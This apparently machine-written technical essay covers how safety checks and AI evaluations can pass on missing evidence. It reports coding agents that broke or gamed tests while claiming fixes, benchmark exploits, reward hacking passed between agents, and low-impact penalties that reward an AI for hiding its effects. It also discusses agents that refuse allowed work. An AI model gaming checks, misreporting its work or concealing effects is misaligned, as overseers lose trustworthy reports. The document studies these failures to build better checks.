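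The most serious harms that AI developers worry about take skill, so a risk assessment can rest largely on a model's inability to cause them. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. Three reviewers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, agreed as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

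Assurance of this sort expires as models improve. The risk of a particular harm is roughly

P(harm) = P(the model attempts it) × P(it succeeds, given an attempt)

Suppose a model would attempt some harmful act in 2% of deployments, and 1% of those attempts would succeed. The risk is 0.02%. If a later model has the same tendencies but succeeds half the time, the risk is 1%, fifty times higher. The first model's test results could all still be correct, but evidence that it was harmless would tell us little about the second.

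Evaluators may also fail to notice when a model gains a capability whose absence had kept it safe. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. It relied partly on other evidence to conclude that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its assessment, that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

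### When stopping is the right answer

Penalizing every unfinished task would be a mistake, because some tasks should remain unfinished. One request in EpiSEM-Bench is to delete a retired production database. In the prohibited version, a careful engineer would also refuse, because the latest backup failed and the last good one is 13 days old, while the rules allow at most six. BeSafe-Bench likewise suggests, based on its web tests, that stopping early can be better than completing a risky operation.

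A fair score must therefore credit justified stopping. In the prohibited version of a task, EpiSEM-Bench requires the agent to find the missing facts and then decline or refer the decision to someone else. If the agent stops in the allowed version, the benchmark records a false abstention. An agent that refuses in both versions may still be acting sensibly if it has no way to recover the missing facts, so a high SBM can reflect justified caution. Refusing is a fault when the agent could have checked the facts and did not, or when it keeps refusing after learning that the action is allowed.

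*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) scores agents more generously. It gives them ordinary office requests with a hidden risk, such as booking a meeting about an employee's poor performance on a calendar that the whole company can see. The agent can book the meeting safely by leaving the reason out of the invitation. Each attempt counts as a safe completion, a deferral or unsafe. A deferral, in which the agent asks the user for clarification or a decision before doing anything harmful, counts as a pass.

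Each model attempted all 110 tasks five times. GPT-6 Astra avoided harm on all five attempts for 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 for 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash for 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro for 9.1%. These rates probably understate safety in ordinary office work, because the researchers selected tasks that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually got wrong. An agent that answered every request with a question to the user would score 100%. The researchers deliberately made passing easier because they mainly wanted to measure harm, and they acknowledge that the score does not fully capture an agent's usefulness.

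The task labels suggest a stricter rule. In 19 of the tasks, the request conflicts with a safety boundary, so the agent should adapt the request or ask. In the other 91, the request is compatible with the boundary, although the agent may still have to use judgment about the details. A scorer could give full credit for a question only where the available records don't settle what the agent should do, and count other questions as safe but incomplete. Credit for asking would not make sense in AeroCopilotBench, because every task is an emergency that requires the crew to act.

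## Checks that pass because the evidence is missing

An agent can have a perfect safety record because it harmed nothing or because nobody recorded the harm. The same ambiguity affects any guarantee about what an observer will find, including one definition of low impact.

### Low impact as undetectability

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) propose several penalties for changing the world. One of them treats an AI as low-impact if nobody could later tell that it had been active. They compare such an AI to a person who may have lived in nineteenth-century London. If we cannot tell from all the evidence available today whether that person existed, the person very likely had little impact.

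An effect can become undetectable by dissipating, as the warmth of a candle spreads through a room until no measurement could detect it. Someone can also conceal an effect that persists, as an embezzler does by altering the accounts while the money is still gone. A penalty based on what people notice would treat the two cases alike, and would reward an AI for hiding the effects of its actions.

To separate them, Armstrong and Levinstein replace the human observer with an ideal one, who has unlimited computing power and complete data about some later time, such as fifty years on. Let X mean that the AI came on and ¬X that a random fault kept it off. The later data are g, the background information is b, and P gives the ideal observer's probabilities. The AI can't calculate P, so it uses its own estimate, E′:

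R = E′(|P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|)

R is zero when the later world is equally likely with and without the AI. This observer could compare altered accounts with every other trace of the missing money, so the alterations would probably not fool them, but the candle's warmth would leave them nothing to find.

However, an observer with all the data might detect any AI, even one that did very little. A second version therefore gives the observer a random sample, and sets R to the smallest share of the data at which the evidence favours one hypothesis by more than 10 to 1. Suppose there are a million records. An AI that reshapes the world leaves traces everywhere, so suppose each record multiplies the odds that the AI is present by 1.001. The observer then needs 2,304 records, or 0.23% of the data. If the AI has less effect and each record multiplies the odds by only 1.00001, the observer needs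 about 23%.

As printed, this formula gives the larger penalty to the wrong AI. Each AI's objective is its task score minus a multiple of R, so the quieter AI, with R = 0.23, would receive a hundred times the penalty of the other. A designer would have to reverse the measure, for example by using 1 − R.

Even then, the measure reflects how widely the traces spread, not how much harm the AI did. An AI that secretly killed one person with no family and no records might leave very little to find fifty years later. The AI also calculates the penalty, and Armstrong and Levinstein worry that it could modify its estimator or the estimator's inputs, which could lower R without lowering its impact. They also suggest exempting the AI's output message from the penalty, because a useful answer is itself a sign that the AI was active, but this leaves the message's content unrestricted.

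### Rewards that depend on observation

Simpler systems can also pass a check because the evidence is missing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, and so could collect the reward by disabling its vision.

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected real cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, a researcher tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication by testing each mutant in a separate environment and removing the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop replicating there, then replicated quickly everywhere else. In another, an automatic repair program had to fix a faulty sorting routine and was scored on whether the routine's output was in order. It produced a routine that always returned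 an empty list, the same answer that satisfied the weak postcondition in the Lean sorting task.

### Coding agents whose work went untested

Coding agents usually run a project's tests before they report that a change works, but the change can stop those tests from running. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. While trying to fix a bug, an agent broke a function that the test software needed at startup. Both requested test suites stopped before reaching their tests, yet the agent reported the bug as fixed. When Gao restored the original function for startup only, the tests ran and the agent's change failed them.

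In another of Gao's cases, the tests ran and passed. The task was to repair a command that should immediately send any text waiting in a buffer. The agent left the command broken and instead made every write send the text. The test wrote text, called the command, and checked only whether text had been sent at some point, so the write was enough to pass. When Gao cleared the record of sent text between the write and the command, the agent's change failed.

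These cases show how an empty pass can arise, but not how often. Several 2026 studies measured how often related problems occur. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files in public projects. In 80.2% of them, the added lines had no explicit check of the program's output or only a weak one, such as a check that some result exists. This figure probably overstates the problem, because it leaves out checks that were already in the edited files. Among newly created files, the share with a strong check ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, so current agents may do better.

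*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) counted individual checks instead. It classified 14.63% of the agents' checks as weak and concluded that agents were not dramatically worse than people. Counting this way leaves out tests that have no checks, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

A test can also pass without examining the part that matters. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at the first test the agent passed in 893 runs of the model Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers then ran the benchmark's hidden tests on the agent's code. 28% of the agent's changes still failed the hidden tests when it had used the test file or module that also held them, compared with 40% when it had used other tests from the project.

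In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs to check whether the agents had earned their passes. In one run, a web page returned only its introduction. The agent stated facts that were not in the text it had received, said it had verified everything, and got full credit.

They also counted confirmed exploits on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, as a share of the tasks each model passed:

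| Model | Passed tasks with a confirmed exploit |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

Many of these agents had found the official solution in the project's records. In those cases the tests did examine working code, but there was no evidence that the agent could have written it. The table therefore doesn't measure how often work goes untested. The models also had different access to those records, so the low rates for the newest models may partly reflect the test setup.

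Agents can learn from each other to submit code that passes a check without solving the task. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed agents examples of code that had passed this way. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 then submitted such code in 15% to 19% of attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 15% to 28%, and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%.

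### Vacuous gates

*Bounded Loops* defines a gate as vacuous if it passes when the work it should check is absent or empty. An agent can pass such a gate on its first attempt by deleting the work. One gate in the study required that a ledger's debits equal its credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger satisfies both conditions. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but nothing enforced this rule.

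The absence can also arise inside the gate. Another gate was supposed to catch invented court cases in legal documents. It worked in three steps:

1. Read a reference file of known reporters, the published series in which court decisions appear.
2. Search the document for citations to those reporters.
3. Look up each citation in the reference file, and reject the document if any is invalid.

The researchers gave the gate an invented case, "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100", and the gate accepted it. The second step found no citations because it searched only for reporters in the file, so the third step had nothing to reject.

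| Document cites | Citations found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A real case in a listed reporter | 1 valid | pass |
| An invented case in a listed reporter | 1 invalid | reject |
| An invented case in an unlisted reporter | none | pass |
| The first and third cases together | 1 valid | pass |

The gate is weakest where users need it most, because an invented case is more likely to name a reporter that the file lacks.

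The general remedy for vacuity is to confirm that the thing being checked exists before checking anything else about it. For example, *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark for removing obsolete code, counts a test file as passing only if at least one test passes and none fails, so a file that skips all its tests doesn't count. For the accounts, the researchers now require every original transaction to remain, which also catches an agent that deletes only some of them.

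The legal gate's search has to find anything that looks like a citation, whether or not its reporter is in the file. Requiring at least one citation would not be enough, as the last row of the table shows. Citations that the gate can't look up should probably go to a person, because rejecting them would also block real cases from unlisted reporters.

The researchers found 14 more vacuous checks in the tests for their own software. One of them, a security test, checked that no tool accepts a file path, and it still passed when they removed all the tools.

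### Checks that the subject answers

*Bounded Loops* also describes self-attestation, in which the subject of a check controls the value that the check depends on. It gives three examples from the researchers' own software:

- Every pass had to include a written reason. The check for blank reasons relied on a function that belonged to the reason itself, so a blank reason could report that it contained text.
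- A test of an installer used a simulated computer that accepted every installation, although many real computers refuse installations of that kind.
- A log of which gate had made each decision took the gate's identity from the gate, which could supply a false one.

Requiring the subject to exist would not fix any of these cases, because nothing is missing. The fix is to get the value from a source that the subject can't influence. This would not help with the empty ledger, which would balance even if an independent accountant checked it.

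The older reward cases also divide into vacuous and self-attested checks. The sorting check was vacuous and needed to require that the output contain all the original numbers. The cleaning robot's check is self-attested because the robot controls what it sees, so a separate camera would help. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty is also self-attested if the AI can alter its own estimator.

### Testing a gate with damaged work

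*Bounded Loops* looks for faulty gates by taking work that a gate correctly accepted, damaging it so that it can no longer serve its purpose, and checking whether the gate still accepts it. This reverses the mutation test from model checking, which changes the requirement and leaves the system alone. The paper labels each change as damaging or harmless before running the gate. If it instead labelled every change that the gate accepted as harmless, every gate would appear perfect.

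According to the abstract, the method was applied to a catalogue of 69 loops, each consisting of an agent's task, a gate and a budget. The list of contributions instead gives a corpus of 57, which is the part of the catalogue that the main measurements cover. However, the paper lists only eleven exclusions, which would leave 58.

The method found 47 defects in gates that had already passed review. The paper calls all of them vacuous, but its own breakdown includes different kinds of failure. In 34 cases the gate accepted damaged work, including 14 where it still did so after a partial repair. In two it rejected good work, and in 11 it found a fault but reported that it had been unable to run.

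The measurement also lost evidence. At first the software could run only one kind of gate, so it covered 34 loops and skipped the others without reporting an error. After the researchers fixed this, gates reported that they could not run on 84 of 233 altered items. Those items dropped out of the calculation, which made the remaining results look perfect.

After repairing the gates, the researchers found no false accepts among 209 damaged items and no false rejections among 62 harmless changes. Without changing the gates again, they then tested them on a new kind of damage. Most of the earlier damage had destroyed a whole file, for example by emptying it or replacing its contents with filler. The new damage removed the content but kept the structure, as in a document with all its headings and no text.

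| | Damage used during repairs | Fresh kind of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged items | 209 | 60 |
| Wrongly accepted | 0 | 14 |
| False-accept rate | 0% | 23.3% |
| 95% interval | 0% to 1.8% | 14.4% to 35.4% |

The gates accepted 21 of the 67 items originally in the fresh set. On review, the researchers found that seven of those 21 were not really damaged. For example, one task required that a set of tests contain no fixed waiting times. Removing the contents of the tests also removed the waiting times, so the gate was right to accept the result.

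The gates had not become worse between the two measurements. The researchers had repaired them until they caught everything in the first set, so the zero false accepts there mainly show that this set could expose no more faults in the gates. The 1.8% upper limit accounts for chance only for damage like that in the first set. If the true rate for the fresh damage had been 1.8%, the chance of 14 or more false accepts in 60 would have been less than one in a hundred billion.

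Three of the 14 came from an incomplete repair. The researchers had earlier fixed a gate that accepted an operations manual with headings but no text, but overlooked three other gates with the same fault. One of these accepted a data processing agreement whose clauses were all empty. Emptying the whole file could not expose the fault, because that also removed the headings, and the gates correctly detected their absence.

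Adding more damage of the same kind would therefore have helped very little. Held-out tests can have the same limitation when they come from the same source as the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) hid a random 30% of each programming problem's tests, up to ten, from the agents. Three programs written by Claude Code, running a 2025 model, passed both the visible and the hidden tests without solving the problem in general. A language model that read the code was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating, and adding the hidden tests improved detection only a little.

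Luo and colleagues met a similar problem when they repaired a benchmark. They blocked the route that an agent had used to reach protected material in one recorded run, and replaying the run confirmed that the route no longer worked. But when agents attempted the task afresh, one agent in seven attempts read another copy of the material. After the researchers removed that copy, no agent reached the material in a fresh attempt.

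A fresh set also stops being fresh once someone uses it to make repairs. The researchers fixed the three overlooked gates in their next release, so a low score on the second set would now be weaker evidence than before.

Testing with damaged work cannot expose the three self-attested checks, because the damage changes only what the agent produced, while those faults are in the software around the gates. Two AI agents found them while auditing that software. The researchers checked each finding by hand but have no estimate of how many such faults the auditors missed.

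## Testing one guarantee for every kind of vacuity

One guarantee can have several of these faults at the same time, and a check that finds one may miss the rest. Suppose a company wants to guarantee that its warehouse robot slows down whenever a person is near. In this invented example, "near" means within 3 metres, and "slow" means moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second or braking to that speed. The rule is:

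G(person → slow)

The company tests the robot in 1,000 episodes of one delivery each. According to the robot's own log, it obeyed the rule in all of them.

### What the log can reveal

Engineers can check the rule before they look at the robot. Dokhanchi and colleagues do this in three steps, testing whether a formula is contradictory or always true, then whether it contains a redundant condition, and then whether any other part has no effect. Of 87 formal requirements for a car, written by participants in a usability study, five failed the first step, nine the second and five the third. One participant was asked to require that the car at some point exceed a speed of 100 and stay above it for 20 seconds, but used "if … then" and produced a formula that is true of every run. The software found this mistake in seven seconds, but two of the vacuity checks took about 5 and 11 hours. The warehouse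 rule passes all three steps.

A parked robot would also obey the rule in all 1,000 episodes, because it is always slow, so the company also counts deliveries. The company's robot completed 950 and a parked one would complete none, so the company's robot at least obeyed the rule while working.

The log records a person in only 20 episodes, once in each. Replacing *slow* with *false* gives the strengthening mutant G ¬person, which holds in the other 980. The conditional vacuity, the share of successful episodes in which the response made no difference, is 980/1,000 = 0.98. The other mutant, G slow, fails in every episode because the robot always reaches full speed at some point, so the robot isn't satisfying the guarantee by always moving slowly.

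### How much 20 encounters can prove

If every encounter independently has the same chance p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has the side effect under study.

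| Unit | n | Calculation | Upper limit on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000 | 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) | 0.3% per episode |
| Encounters | 20 | 1 − 0.05^(1/20) | 13.9% per encounter |

Both limits are correct, but the first applies only where people appear as rarely as they did in the tests. If the company moves the robot to an aisle where it meets someone on every trip, the test results are compatible with a violation on up to 13.9% of trips. The company would need 299 encounters without a violation to bring the limit per encounter below 1%. That would take about 15,000 episodes at 20 encounters per 1,000 episodes.

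Twenty encounters with the same worker in the same aisle may not be independent. Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026), in *RoboVAST*, ran each of thousands of simulated navigation scenarios 20 times. In their safety tests, 94% of the failed runs came from scenarios in which all 20 runs failed, so repeating a scenario usually added little information. The share was 33% in longer tests with noisy or missing sensor data, where chance played a larger role. If the 20 warehouse encounters came from five situations, and repeating a situation always gave the same result, n would be 5 and the limit would rise to 45%.

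### What the log missed

The log records only the people the robot's sensor detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone who finds no harmful events to ask how thorough the detection methods were. The company checks the sensor by reviewing its 1,000 episodes with an independent tracker that uses ceiling cameras.

The tracker finds 10 more encounters, each in a different episode from the 20 in the log. In four of these 10, the robot passed the person at full speed. It therefore broke the rule in 4 of 30 encounters, or 13.3%, and the 95% upper limit is now about 28%. The earlier limit of 13.9% covered only encounters that the sensor reported.

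In the other six missed encounters, the robot was already moving slowly, perhaps because it was turning a corner. It obeyed the rule, but it could not have been responding to a person it had not detected. In some of the 20 logged encounters, the robot may also have been slow for a reason other than the person. The company can check by repeating each one in simulation without the person to see whether the robot still slows at the same place.

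The vacuity score would not have revealed the faulty sensor. With the tracker's data, 996 episodes satisfy the rule and 970 of those contain no person, so the score changes only from 0.98 to 0.97. Running another 15,000 episodes with the same log wouldn't have helped either, because the sensor would have kept missing people. The tracker also needs to be checked against the 20 people that the sensor detected. If it missed some of them, both systems probably missed other people.

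The company also has a proof that the robot can stop before it hits anyone. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves a result of this kind for a robot with speed v and braking power b, when people approach at a speed of at most V. Leaving out the robot's reaction time, the distance it needs is:

v²/(2b) + V × v/b

A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared travels 1 metre before it stops. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time, so the total distance needed is 2.5 metres, which fits within the 3-metre zone. On a wet floor that halves the robot's deceleration, the distance needed doubles to 5 metres.

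Six of the 30 encounters took place on a wet floor. The proof assumes dry-floor braking, so its guarantee holds vacuously for those six and does not show that the robot could have stopped in time. A run-time monitor could detect the weaker braking, but only after the robot started braking. The company could have found this gap earlier by comparing the proof's assumptions with the cleaning schedule.

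### The order of the checks

The cheapest checks should come first, since any of them may show that the guarantee needs rewriting before anyone installs a camera.

| Order | Check | What it exposed | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse the rule alone | No fault | Usually little computing, occasionally hours |
| 2 | Score a parked robot | The rule demands no work | One short calculation |
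| 3 | Count triggers and test the mutants | 980 episodes contain no logged response to a person | The existing log |
| 4 | Calculate the limit per encounter | A clean record allows up to 13.9% violations | Arithmetic |
| 5 | Compare test conditions with the proof's assumptions | The braking proof does not cover wet floors | Cleaning records |
| 6 | Compare the log with an independent tracker | 10 missed people and four violations | Cameras and time to review the footage |
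| 7 | Stage more encounters | Not yet run | A simulator, then a test area |

The company should repeat steps 3 to 5 after the tracker has corrected the data. It won't know until then that the wet floor affected six of 30 encounters. It should also run the tracker before staging more encounters, because otherwise it would score the new tests with a sensor that misses people.

### Staging encounters without endangering anyone

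Asking workers to step in front of a robot that has just missed 10 people would be reckless. Simulation is safer, but the tester still has to confirm that the hazard occurred. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, injected 1,600 faults into simulated robot arms, for example by hiding an object from the camera or overriding a gripper command. All the faults took effect, but only 1,230 runs (76.9%) reached the intended hazard. The other 370 ended in ordinary task failures.

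Counting those 370 runs makes the robots look safer. Violations occurred in 699 runs, which is 44% of all the runs but 57% of the runs that reached the hazard. The choice can even change which fault looks worse:

| Fault | Runs | Reached the hazard | Violations | Share of all runs | Share of runs that reached the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden object | 200 | 150 | 85 | 42.5% | 56.7% |
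| Overridden gripper command | 200 | 103 | 76 | 38.0% | 73.8% |

In a separate comparison, Tian and colleagues ran 600 episodes without faults and 600 with the simulator's ordinary random variation. None contained a violation or reached a target hazard, the latter partly by definition because these episodes had no injected faults. When they injected faults using their method, 182 of 515 valid runs contained a violation.

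Testers can also directly simulate a failure to detect a person. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) records a driving system's actions on a clear road and replays them in a scene with an obstacle, as if the system had not seen it. The warehouse company could replay a delivery from an empty aisle with a simulated person in the way. This would test whether a backup system stops the robot, but not how often the main sensor misses people. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) adds a measure of how severe a failure's consequences are, which would distinguish a robot that passes someone at 2.9 metres from one that drives straight at them.

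Some failures are too rare to find by running ordinary simulations. According to *SCARCE* (2026), estimating a probability of about 1 in 100,000 with a 10% relative error takes on the order of 10 million independent runs. Subset simulation needs fewer runs because it divides the rare event into more likely steps. In the warehouse, the steps might be that a person enters the aisle, comes close, disappears behind a rack, turns back and steps out in front of the robot. The tester keeps the runs that complete one step and starts new runs from there. If each of the five steps has a 1 in 10 chance, about 4,500 independent runs per step would give the same precision, or 22,500 in total. In practice the runs aren't independent, so the tester would need more. The method also needs a score for how close a run is to failure, and *SCARCE* notes that designing one by hand requires detailed knowledge of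 how failures happen.

Importance sampling instead makes rare conditions more common in the tests, then reweights the results to match how often those conditions really occur. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops a version with guarantees for a finite number of samples. Suppose the company simulates equal numbers of encounters on wet and dry floors and finds violations in 10% of the wet-floor encounters and 1% of the dry-floor ones. The raw average is 5.5%, but only 6 of the 30 real encounters (20%) were on a wet floor, so the corrected rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. With so few real encounters, the true wet-floor share could plausibly be from 8% to 39%, which would put the corrected rate between 1.7% and 4.5%.

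A search for failures does not measure how often a system fails. Adaptive stress testing, which *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes, uses reinforcement learning to find a system's most likely failures. If it finds 50 collisions in 100 attempts, the company has 50 cases to study, but this does not mean the robot crashes on half its trips.

Computing time may not be the main obstacle, since Pasch and colleagues simulated about 1,800 hours of robot operation in roughly seven hours on a large computing cluster. But they leave comparison with real robots to future work, and Tian and colleagues warn that contact forces, sensing and timing can differ on real hardware. A careful company would therefore repeat a sample of its simulated encounters in a closed test area, with moving dummies instead of people.

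### Rewarding a robot for meeting people

Bacchiani's advice to retrain towards policies that exercise the safety clause is reasonable in FrozenLake, where crossing the *act* square harms nobody. In the warehouse, following it could put people at risk, because the clause is triggered by a person near a moving machine.

Suppose the company gives its robot 10 points per delivery and a bonus of 1 point each time it slows down for someone. On the direct route it meets an average of 0.03 people per trip, so it earns an average of 10.03 points. On a detour through the packing area it loses 2 points for the extra time but passes five people. The detour therefore earns 10 − 2 + 5 = 13 points, so the robot learns to take it.

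The vacuity score then improves from 0.97 to nearly zero, but if the robot breaks the rule in 1% of encounters on either route, violations rise from 3 to 500 per 10,000 deliveries. Requiring a minimum number of encounters per episode would have the same effect, because it would also reward the robot for seeking people out.

The company can avoid this by letting the tester instead of the robot decide when encounters happen. In simulation, it can place people on whatever route the robot takes and penalize violations without rewarding encounters. The robot then practices slowing down and has no incentive to seek people out.

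### Training against the detector

A robot can also lower its vacuity score without meeting anyone. Suppose its person detector is trained together with the rest of its policy, and the reward depends on the score. The detector could learn to report a person at the start of every trip, while the robot stands still at the loading dock. Every episode would contain a trigger and a correct response, so the score would be 0. After 1,000 false encounters without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate would be 0.3% per encounter. These figures would look excellent even though the robot would be no better at slowing down for real people.

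This robot is hypothetical, but Yan and colleagues' language models learned to write trivial specifications under a similar pressure. Choosing the best of many trained robots by their vacuity scores creates a weaker version of this pressure, even if no robot is rewarded for its score.

The ceiling tracker would expose the false reports as long as the company kept it out of training. If the tracker's results became part of the reward, the robot could learn to drive fast where the cameras can't see. The company would then need another source of evidence, such as occasional inspections by people at places and times the robot can't predict.

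The final tests need similar protection. Tian and colleagues fix their list of tests and its order before they see any results, so nobody can drop a test because the robot is failing it. As with the damaged work used to test gates, engineers should prepare a new list after each round of retraining. It should include kinds of encounter that earlier lists lacked, such as a person kneeling behind a pallet.
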